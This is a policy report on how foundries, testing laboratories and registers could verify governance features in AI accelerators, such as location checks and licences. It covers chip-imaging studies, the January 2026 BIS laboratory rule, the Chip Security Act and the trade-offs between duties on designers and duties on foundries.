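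The comparison fails when each designer builds the feature in its own way. Two security processors can do the same job without sharing any group of shapes. Even one designer's circuit changes when software lays it out again, because the software mixes the circuit's gates with neighbouring logic. The foundry would then have to work out the circuit's purpose from its shapes, which researchers have managed only for small circuits. Metering is particularly hard to check by comparison, because a designer would naturally put the counters next to the compute units they monitor, so there may be no single block to compare.

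As a compromise, each designer could register its own block. A laboratory would examine the block once, with the designer's help, and give the foundry an approved copy for later comparisons. This suits a company that reuses the same security processor in several products, but every redesign would need a new examination.

### Comparing finished chips with their layouts

Checking the layout file is enough only if the foundry makes what the file describes. Under an international agreement that covered SMIC, for example, other governments might want proof that SMIC had not left the feature out. Researchers have tested one way to check, by comparing finished chips with their layouts under an electron microscope.

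*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison et al., 2023) describes a rare public experiment of this kind on four chips from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations. One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips, so the group had both the chips and their design files. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). The others then searched for the differences between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were.

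Each file had ten changes at random positions. At four of them, the chip contained a logic cell (a small standard circuit, such as one gate) where the file showed only filler. At the other six, the chip and the file had different cells.

The researchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they could see the bottom layer, then took several thousand pictures. Software stitched the pictures together, lined them up with the layout and cut out the image of each cell. Where the layout showed filler, the software looked for vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright spots. It compared every other cell with a model cell of the same type.

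| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among about 3.4 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where noisy images made cells harder to tell apart and a speck of dust could hide a whole row. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope built for chip imaging to improve the results.

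Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures using the positions of the vias in each cell. They found all 24 replaced cells. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, because the software misidentified bright specks as vias. The 28-nanometre analysis took about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of human review.

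Even with better analysis, a clean result can't rule out every alteration. In all four chips' cell libraries, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different jobs but look almost identical in these pictures. An honest designer can avoid such cells with little effect on the chip's size or speed. Leaving them out of a 28-nanometre test design increased its area by 0.013% and slowed it by about 0.05%.

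Newer chips would be harder to check. Cells already looked more alike at 28 nanometres than in the older generations, and Dorschel and colleagues expect this to continue as features shrink. The 28-nanometre generation is also several steps behind the processes used for current accelerators, which are much larger as well. The 28-nanometre pictures covered 0.962 square millimetres in 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need

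36 × 814 ÷ 0.962 ≈ 30,500 hours

or about three and a half years, to photograph the bottom layer of a die the size of Nvidia's H100. Smaller transistors also need finer pictures. Several microscopes could share the work, but the false alarms would still pile up. At the 28-nanometre rate of about 245 per million cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce 245,000 of them.

Checking only the governance block is far more practical than checking the whole chip. At a rate of about one false alarm per 4,000 cells, a block of 100,000 cells would give about 25, which one person could review in an afternoon. The laboratory destroys each chip it examines, so it can test only a sample.

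Both studies looked for changes made by a dishonest foundry. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is harmless, and Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design company is honest. If a dishonest designer leaves the feature out, an honest foundry will make a chip that matches the layout, and comparing the two will not reveal the omission.

Part of the method still helps against a dishonest designer. A laboratory could buy a chip on the open market and compare it with the standard block's reference copy instead of the designer's file, without help from the designer or the foundry. A missing block should also be much easier to notice than one changed cell among a million. Imaging can also confirm that the chips on sale match the layout the foundry inspected, which would expose a designer who submitted one file for inspection and had another manufactured elsewhere.

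These pictures show the cells but not the many layers of wiring above them. They can help show that a feature is present, but dependence has to be tested in other ways.

### Does the rest of the chip depend on it?

Governance features differ in how much they need the chip's computation to depend on them. A renewable licence is useless unless the compute units slow down when it expires. A location check can work even if the chip calculates normally without it, because the exporter or regulator notices when a chip stops replying, and enforcement then happens outside the chip. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes rough location signals as a way for agencies to prioritise chips that go silent or turn up in the wrong country.

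For a licence, testers can combine three methods.

**Connection checks.** Once standard software has matched the designer's list of gates to the layout, an engineer can trace the wires back from the circuits that control the speed of the compute units. If none of them leads to the licence block, the block can't be limiting the chip. If one does, a signal could travel between them, but the engineer still doesn't know what the chip does with it. A foundry could run this check if it had the designer's list of gates, but it would see much more of the design than if it compared only one block.

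**Formal verification.** The designer's source code shows what the circuits are supposed to do. An engineer writes a requirement in mathematical form, such as

if the licence is not valid, then operations per second ≤ limit

and software tries to prove that it holds for every possible sequence of inputs. If it doesn't hold, the software produces a sequence that breaks it. Ordinary testing can't cover every case. A circuit with only 100 one-bit memory elements has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. Formal tools avoid this by reasoning about huge groups of states at once.

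Formal verification tools still struggle with large designs, so engineers would probably verify the licence controller and its connections to the compute units on their own, rather than the whole accelerator. The proof also covers only the requirement the engineers wrote down, so it doesn't cover any operating mode that the requirement leaves out.

A proof about source code applies to the finished chip only if each later version of the design matches the one before it:

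| Step | What it establishes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The source code meets the requirement | Designer or laboratory |
| Equivalence check | The list of gates behaves like the source code | Designer or laboratory |
| Connection check | The layout contains those gates and wires | Laboratory or foundry |
| File comparison | The foundry is making masks from that layout | Foundry |

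Designers already run the equivalence and connection checks to catch their own mistakes. The added work is mainly writing the requirement and letting an outsider watch or repeat the steps. The foundry's part is small but necessary, because only the foundry knows which file it used to make the masks.

**Functional tests.** A laboratory can also run the finished product and see what happens. Suppose a rule required an unlicensed H100 to stay below a TPP of 1,600. At 16-bit precision, that is

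1,600 ÷ (2 × 16) = 50 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second

compared with 494.5 trillion when the chip runs normally. The laboratory would time the same calculation with a valid licence, an expired one and none at all, and the speed should fall by about 90% without a valid licence. For a location check, it would ping a chip at a known address and confirm that the signature matches the public key registered for that chip.

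These tests cover the firmware, which formal proofs about the circuits leave out, but they reveal only how the chip behaves in the situations the laboratory tries. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend functional and electrical tests as a cheap routine measure that adds to physical inspection but can't replace it. The tests also can't replace inspection when the designer is dishonest, because the designer knows the chip much better than the tester does.

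### Is it still switched on after sale?

No one can tell whether a governance feature is present and works until after the foundry has finished its work, because firmware installation, fuse settings and key registration all come later and don't appear in the chip's layout. Even a foundry that runs the test machine may not know what each fuse controls, and the designer can replace the firmware years after the sale.

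Some proposed features are meant to change after sale. CNAS describes a limit on high-speed connections between chips that the exporter could adjust as AI training methods changed. A foundry could confirm that the chip has an adjustable limit, but not what the limit will be later.

A foundry may see little of a governance feature such as Nvidia's existing location check. According to Tang and Tran, the check is software that can indicate which country a chip is in, and it appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips, a generation newer than the H100. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the software is optional. A foundry could make every Blackwell die without knowing whether its buyer will run the software.

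A regulator can test whether a feature is active by contacting the chip. This is easier if the chip can sign a report of the firmware it is running, which the regulator can compare with a list of approved versions. CNAS notes that Google already uses a hardware feature to check remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Google owns both the chips and the data centres, whereas a regulator would have to check chips whose owners may have a reason to mislead it.

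Location checks also have limited precision. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran estimated that early versions could place a chip within a few hundred miles of a trusted landmark. Near a border, a check that coarse can flag lawful chips or miss diverted ones, so regulators would need to follow up some results with a visit. Tang and Tran also think it would be very difficult to verify chip use inside China, where the US government has little leverage.

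### The laboratory test in the January 2026 rule

The United States already requires independent tests for one group of AI chips. In January 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule opened case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must already be on sale in the United States. The rule also requires an outside laboratory to confirm the chips' "technical capabilities and functions" before each shipment leaves the country.

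The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it. It can't own a stake in any company involved in the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends the case-by-case policy for its clients until they find another laboratory.

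BIS names four figures that the laboratory must confirm. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for the H200.

| Measurement | Meaning | H200 | Limit in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Computing power, adjusted for bit length | 15,824 | Below 21,000 |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | Data moved to and from memory each second | 4,800 GB/s | Below 6,500 GB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Data moved over the chip's other connections each second | About 1,030 GB/s | The figure in the application |
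| Copackaged DRAM capacity | Memory inside the chip's package | 141 GB | The figure in the application |

The testing is meant to ensure that exporters ship only chips that meet BIS's technical criteria, according to *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a client note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. A laboratory can measure all four figures by running programs on the chip, without opening it or seeing the design. But it has to confirm that each figure is no higher than the one in the application, and programs rarely reach a chip's theoretical peak. A slow result therefore doesn't prove that the chip has no faster mode, so the laboratory also needs reliable information about how the designer configured the chip.

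The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. If a share *p* of the chips differs from the description and the laboratory picks *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip whose governance feature is missing or broken, an inspector needs to test 59 randomly chosen chips if 5% are faulty, and 299 if 1% are. Sampling works well for detecting a fault that affects a whole production run, but could miss a handful of altered chips in a large shipment.

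### How the requirement has worked

The laboratories had little to test at first. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but none had received any. Abdullahi's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* attributed the delay partly to Beijing, which had not accepted the licence terms or the route through the United States.

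In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that they must stay in Hong Kong. A location check accurate to a few hundred miles couldn't confirm that the chips were there, because Hong Kong borders the mainland city of Shenzhen.

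The route also has a financial purpose. Tang and Tran explain that sending chips made in Taiwan through an American laboratory makes them subject to a 25% US tariff. The test may have been meant more to bring the chips into the country than to resolve doubts about Nvidia's figures, which its many customers can check themselves.

### Could the laboratories test governance features?

The rule's wording could cover tests of governance features. The laboratory confirms the capabilities and functions "described in the exporter's license application", and BIS gives its four figures as examples. BIS also says in its press release that the tests verify "performance and security". But the application requires only performance figures, power use and an explanation of any changes to the model, so the laboratory has no governance feature to confirm. BIS could add a question about location checks or licences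 to the application, and the laboratory could then test the exporter's answer.

The existing arrangement would also help because the laboratory already has the finished product, which the foundry may never see, and can run it with its real firmware and fuse settings. Unlike the designer, the laboratory has no stake in the sale.

Testing governance features would be harder than checking TPP, because TPP has a published formula and no official standard sets out what a working location check must do. Two laboratories could certify the same chip using different tests. BIS would first have to specify the required behaviour, including how quickly the chip must reply and what happens when it has no internet connection. The H200 is also a poor chip to start with, because Nvidia's location software appears not to support it.

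Sampling would also be insufficient for keys, since each chip has its own. The laboratory would have to request a signature from every chip and match it to the register. If each request took a minute, 100 test stations could get through 100,000 chips in about 17 hours.

A certificate issued before export would describe the chip only as it was when tested, and the owner could install different firmware a month later. Regulators would need continued remote checks to detect such a change, and Tang and Tran already consider the H200 conditions difficult to audit once the chips are in China. The laboratory could contribute most by confirming that a feature works and that the register has the right keys. If a chip later stopped responding to checks, regulators could then be more confident that the cause was not a defective feature or a wrong key.

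Such a test would miss most accelerators because the requirement covers only certain exports from the United States to China and Macau. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a server maker in Malaysia installs for a German customer is never tested in an American laboratory. To cover such chips, BIS would have to route far more chips through the United States or accept laboratories near the packaging plants in Asia, which the January rule does not allow.

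## Four ways to require a governance feature through foundries

No law in force in December 2026 requires a foundry to check whether a chip contains a governance feature. The 2025 foundry rule covers customers, transistor counts and performance, and the laboratory test that BIS introduced in January 2026 covers only the performance of certain chips bound for China. Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track AI chips abroad, but the act may not cover foundries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the act that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, exempts companies that manufacture the chips without designing them.

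A government that wanted to use foundries anyway would have at least four options, which it could combine. It could reserve approved status for designers that promise the feature, or it could require foundries to demand a laboratory certificate before manufacture, supply a standard security block for every accelerator, or register a unique key for each chip.

### Reserving approved status for designers that promise the feature

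BIS could start with its existing list of approved designers and specify what the feature has to do, such as answer a location ping with a signed reply. A designer applying for approval would submit the usual details about its owners and record-keeping, and attest that every data-centre accelerator it sends for manufacture after a set date has the feature. When an order for such a chip arrived, the foundry would look up the designer, collect a short attestation for that chip and file it as proof that it had asked. The government would have the designer's signed promise that the chip has the feature.

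The condition should apply only to accelerators, because several approved designers, including Block and Boeing, don't sell any. This scheme would cost little and take months rather than years to set up, since the committee that vets designers already exists. It is also the weakest of the four, because nobody examines the chip. A false statement to BIS can lead to prosecution, but that threat would worry Nvidia much more than a short-lived shell company.

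Designers whose chips stay in countries without a licence requirement, such as Germany, could also refuse to add the feature and lose almost nothing.

A bigger reward might persuade more companies. In 2024, CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and promise that new export restrictions would not apply to chips that had them. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, makes a similar case for location checks. In its view, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which help smugglers. It argues that if BIS could tell which country a chip was in, it could let American companies export more. For such incentives to work, designers would have to believe that the next administration would keep the promise, and the short life of the AI Diffusion Rule gives them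 reason to doubt it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on controls over freely downloadable AI models, argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle than technology. It describes a 2025 proposal by Van Beek to require continuous licensing of the chips that power the most advanced models, along with tamper-resistant modules and geofencing, which stops a chip working outside permitted areas. The paper raises the question of why the leading AI countries would accept such chips, and suggests starting with subsidised pilots in health systems, farm advice services and schools, where the benefits would be easiest to see. These pilots would test the technology, but the buyers are probably too small to change what Nvidia puts in its main products.

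### Demanding a laboratory certificate before manufacture

Under a certificate scheme, the foundry would rely on evidence from an independent laboratory instead of the designer's promise. The designer would give the laboratory its source code, list of gates and finished layout file. The laboratory would check that the feature meets the requirement and that the layout contains it. It would then sign a certificate that includes the layout's hash, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if even one wire is moved.

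At tape-out, the foundry would:

1. calculate the hash of the file it received
2. compare it with the hash in the certificate
3. check the laboratory's signature against a public list
4. make the masks only if everything matched.

Checking the hash takes minutes, and nobody at the foundry has to interpret the design. The foundry must calculate the hash before it adds filler or inserts licensed memory blocks, because both change the file.

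The certificate covers only the circuits, so the designer could still ship the chip with firmware that does not use them. Fixing a fault unrelated to the feature also changes the hash, so the designer needs a new certificate. The laboratory could issue it quickly if it only had to confirm that the fix left the feature unchanged.

The nearest precedent is Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories test the security of products such as the chips in passports and bank cards. These evaluations commonly take months and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fee is small compared with the cost of designing an accelerator, but the delay could cost a designer much more than the fee. Designers could avoid most of the delay by involving the laboratory early, leaving only the comparison with the final layout to do at tape-out.

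The scheme would also need enough laboratories. Suppose that 100 designers each submit two new or corrected layouts a year, and that one team needs four weeks for each:

100 × 2 × 4 = 800 team-weeks

At 48 working weeks a year, that is about 17 teams. Engineers with the right skills are scarce, and the designers would be competing to hire them.

Foundries might worry about liability to customers whose orders they refuse, and to the government if a certificate turns out to be wrong. A clear legal duty to refuse orders without a certificate would protect them from those customers. The rule could also protect a foundry that accepted a wrong certificate, if it had checked the hash and signature and had no other reason for suspicion. This limit is fair because the foundry earns so little from each chip. A good H100 die costs roughly $700, less than 3% of the finished chip's price of around $25,000.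 But foundries should still have to check their customers, because a shell company with a valid certificate for its design could be buying for Huawei.

TSMC and Samsung do not appear to have taken a public position on feature mandates. TSMC has argued that it can't see where its customers' chips end up. A duty that ends with a matching certificate would be more consistent with that argument than one that made TSMC responsible for how the chip behaves after sale.

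Foundries could also object that customers would move their orders, but if a rule covered TSMC, Samsung and Intel, designers in allied countries would have no comparable foundry to use. Companies outside the United States could still use SMIC if they accepted older technology and the risk of American sanctions, but most would find it cheaper to get a certificate.

### Supplying a standard security block

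The foundry could also provide the feature itself as a standard block. A contractor would design the block and laboratories would test it. Each foundry would include it in the files it gives customers, and chip designers would place it on their chips and connect it. The foundry would check each layout against a reference copy of the block and reject any that did not contain an exact match.

The foundry could then be certain that the block was on the die. Even a block of one square millimetre would occupy only about 0.12% of an H100 die. Most of the cost would come from making a separate version for each process.

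The main weakness is that a designer could include the block and let the rest of the chip ignore it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks throughout the accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. This would take the accelerator's designers considerable work. It would also complicate the foundry's check, because the proposed blocks differ from one another so that one trick can't defeat them all. The foundry would need a reference copy of every variant.

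In this design, the blocks generate random numbers, and each new authorisation has to match them, so an owner can't reuse an old one. The chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of these numbers, which could worry operators of data centres kept disconnected from the internet, because someone might hide stolen data in the message. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, so leaking it this way would take about 100 million messages. But an encryption key is a few dozen bytes and would fit in one message, so the concern is reasonable for the most secret sites.

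Chip designers also object that a control mechanism is a security weakness. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that building kill switches and back doors into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The Clipper chip supports his argument. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that its users could defeat the government's back door and still use the encryption. The chip used a code of only 16 bits to check the data that gave officials access, so a user could try false data until some passed, on average after about 65,000 attempts.

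The objection is strongest against a block that can shut down the chip, because an attacker who found a flaw could disable many companies' data centres at once. A block that only signs location replies is much less dangerous, since an attacker who defeated it could make a smuggled chip appear to be somewhere else but could not stop other people's chips from working. CNAS warns against rushing untested mechanisms into products and recommends public funding for hardware security research first. It also points out that expiring licences would force owners to update their chips regularly, which would help designers fix weaknesses remotely. These updates could not fix a flaw in the silicon, which would stay in every chip until its owner replaced it.

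### Registering a key for every chip

A register would start at the wafer test, where each working die would generate a key pair and output only the public key. If the test machine generated the keys instead, whoever ran it could keep copies of the private keys. The test machine would record each public key with the wafer's number and the die's position. The packaging company would add the finished product's serial number, and later sellers would add the buyer and country.

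The foundry is in the best position to know whether any chips are missing. If a designer orders 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, 600,000 dies should appear in the register as either working or scrapped. If the register lists 350,000 working dies and 200,000 scrapped ones, someone has to explain the other 50,000.

Such a register might have exposed Sophgo. It would have listed millions of large dies under the company's name that no server maker reported receiving. BIS could then have asked questions long before the teardown. Sophgo could have tried to record good dies as scrap and ship them, so the foundry would also have to destroy the scrap or have someone witness its destruction.

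A register of 20 million chips with one kilobyte for each would take up about 20 gigabytes, less than the storage in most phones. Chips such as the H100 can already identify themselves and sign messages, so they could join it without any change to the silicon. Most of the cost would come from keeping the register accurate after sale, since every resale, repair and retirement needs an update.

Foreign buyers may not want a US government agency to hold a list of all their AI chips. China has already objected to location features. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a weaker accelerator made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, so a proposal that had not been enacted had already damaged trust in an Nvidia product.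 Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

The Center for AI Safety says that ping-based checks protect privacy and don't allow government surveillance. A ping can reveal only a chip's rough location, not what it is calculating. But a foreign buyer still has to trust that the chip does nothing else, and very few buyers can examine the silicon. The register could store only the region where each chip is supposed to be and leave the owner's name with the seller until an investigator had a reason to ask. Several countries could also run it jointly. Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute suggests a similar arrangement for chip licences, in which several independent parties would have to agree before a chip could run. China would probably insist on such shared control before accepting any register under a treaty.

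### The Chip Security Act

Congress has taken a different approach in the Chip Security Act, which would require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The June 2026 version covers products in 3A090 and related categories, but excludes ordinary processors, network switches, and products neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

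The version allows several kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location pings through secure software or firmware
- other methods that the Secretary considers reliable enough.

The U.S. Senate bill introduced in May 2025 had only a one-sentence definition, which already allowed physical measures but did not list audits or attestations.

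The duty applies to shipments, so it would fall mainly on exporters. The June version does not specify exactly who is responsible, and it requires the Secretary to ask the public which categories of people the requirement should cover. However, it would exempt a company that fabricates a chip unless the company also designs that chip. TSMC would be exempt, while Intel would be responsible for its own accelerators but not for those it makes for other companies.

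The Act would not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and it would not apply to chips inside the United States. Its main requirement covers only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. These limits would keep a standard security block out of the first requirements, but BIS would keep its other powers under export law.

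Foundries might still have to provide information. The Secretary could keep a record of each product's location and current user, and could require anyone involved in its design, manufacture or sale to supply that information. BIS could use this power to collect keys and serial numbers from TSMC without making TSMC check for a feature. Rehman criticises the Act for making the record optional, because the record could later help governments verify a treaty.

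The Act allows plenty of time. If the President signed the June version on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required on exports | 31 December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2028 |
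| Last day to require any that it recommends | 31 December 2030 |

Rehman notes that the May 2025 version gave the Commerce Department only 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadline. The wording also softened between March and June 2026. The March version that Rehman quotes required a rule making companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location. The June version says only that the rule "may include" that duty. It also limits the first requirement to what the Commerce Department recommends in its report.

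The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, wtfvote.us' copy of the congressional record. The week before, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senators would add the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, and that much of the technology industry opposed all three.

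On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to adding the chip measures to the defence bill, which removed the last obstacle. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as his first public sign of support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the final bill could appear within days. Until then, the exemption for foundries could still change.

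The other two bills would not require governance features but would affect how useful those features are. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months, which would make smuggling them more profitable and location checks more valuable. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which could slow SMIC's growth. A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report illegal exports, which could help expose shell companies whose paperwork looks valid to a foundry. It passed the Senate in May, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

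### What the chip industry thinks of tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its engineers seem to have been more optimistic in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives told him they could implement the measures, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

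Trade associations also want proof that location checks work on a global scale before Congress requires them. The Center for AI Safety calls this a "Catch-22", because companies that oppose deployment can then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against it. It adds that chips already send their owners data on temperature and power use, so adding location would be a small technical change. The associations' concern about scale is reasonable, since a system that wrongly flagged 1% of a million chips would give BIS 10,000 false leads. Introducing the checks gradually, starting with the countries where smugglers are most active, would address both concerns, and the June version allows mechanisms to differ by region.

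Nvidia itself has since begun something similar, announcing on 30 November that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the software is free. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signals from servers and communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) adds that a new head of compliance will report to the chief executive and the board.

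The announcement weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible. But 100,000 chips is a small share of Nvidia's sales, and these customers have agreed to run the software, which smugglers will not do. The useful information will come from customers who stop reporting their chips when they should still be reporting them.

### Should the duty fall on designers or foundries?

The Chip Security Act would make exporters, and in practice designers such as Nvidia, responsible for tracking. That suits features that depend on firmware, while a foundry is better placed to stop a dishonest designer before the chip exists. The two duties would have different effects in several common situations:

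| Situation | Duty on the exporter or designer | Duty on the foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells a chip and the buyer later disables the location software | The exporter may have to report it | No effect |
| A shell company orders accelerators without the feature | The company breaks the law, but may have vanished by the time anyone notices | The foundry refuses the order |
| A factory in Arizona makes a chip for a data centre in Texas | The Chip Security Act would not apply | A new law could cover it |
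| A buyer already owns the chip | The designer can offer new firmware | No effect |
| SMIC makes a chip for a Chinese company | Hard to enforce | Hard to enforce |

A duty on exporters would require no changes to chip hardware and would cover the companies that already deal with BIS. But it works best on companies with a reputation and assets to lose, so a tracking duty on Sophgo, for example, would have achieved very little.

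A duty on foundries would catch more of these customers but would also add work to every legitimate order. The duty would be more reasonable if it applied only to designers that BIS had not approved. Nvidia could then deal with BIS directly, while an unknown designer would need a certificate before TSMC made its masks. Large companies would have an advantage over start-ups, as they already do under the foundry rule. A public subsidy for start-ups' certificates would reduce that advantage.

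### From mandate to the first compliant chips

How soon a mandate has any effect depends mainly on whether it needs new circuits. A condition on approved status that Nvidia could meet with its existing software could take effect as soon as BIS finished the rule. A register of chips that already have keys would need an agency to run it and new software at the test machines, which might add several months. A standard security block would take much longer because it needs new circuits.

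The table gives an estimate of how long the block would take if a law passed on 31 December 2026. Designers rarely publish their schedules, so the estimate combines times from several sources.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules detailed enough to start work | 9 months | 12 months | Deadlines for proposed and final rules in the June version of the Chip Security Act |
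| Develop the block and finish the layout | 12 months | 24 months | Published estimate for a separate security processor |
| Correct a fault and order new masks | 0 | 6 months | Assumption |
| Tape-out to volume shipments | 12 months | 12 months | Nvidia's Rubin, taped out by August 2025 for shipment in the second half of 2026 |
| Total | 33 months | 54 months | |

The first compliant chips would therefore ship in volume between about October 2029 and July 2031. The earlier date assumes that designers start work while the rule is still a proposal that could change, that the first silicon works, and that the new block fits into an accelerator already due for tape-out. A company that had just finished a design would probably wait for its next one.

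If the mandate applied only to new tape-outs, foundries could keep making old designs for years. The H200 that Nvidia shipped to China in 2026, for example, uses the same processor die as the H100 from 2022. If the mandate applied to every wafer, designers would have to withdraw products that customers had already ordered.

The estimate leaves out the chips sold before the block arrives. In the last quarter of 2025, the four big designers that use TSMC sold computing power equal to about 4.4 million H100s. At that rate, they would sell the equivalent of about 48 million H100s in 33 months and 79 million in 54 months. Actual sales are likely to be higher because production is growing.

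Growth in sales would also make the older chips less important. If sales of computing power doubled every year, the chips sold in the two years after the block arrived would account for three-quarters of all computing power ever sold. In the meantime, the government could require new firmware for many of the older chips, although it would have to find their owners first.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a reason to start early. It rates 20 possible mechanisms by technical readiness and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. It also warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes hardware rules practical, is declining while the most important mechanisms still need years of research. In the slow case above, the first compliant chips would arrive in 2031, when SMIC and new manufacturers such as Rapidus could have a larger market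 share.
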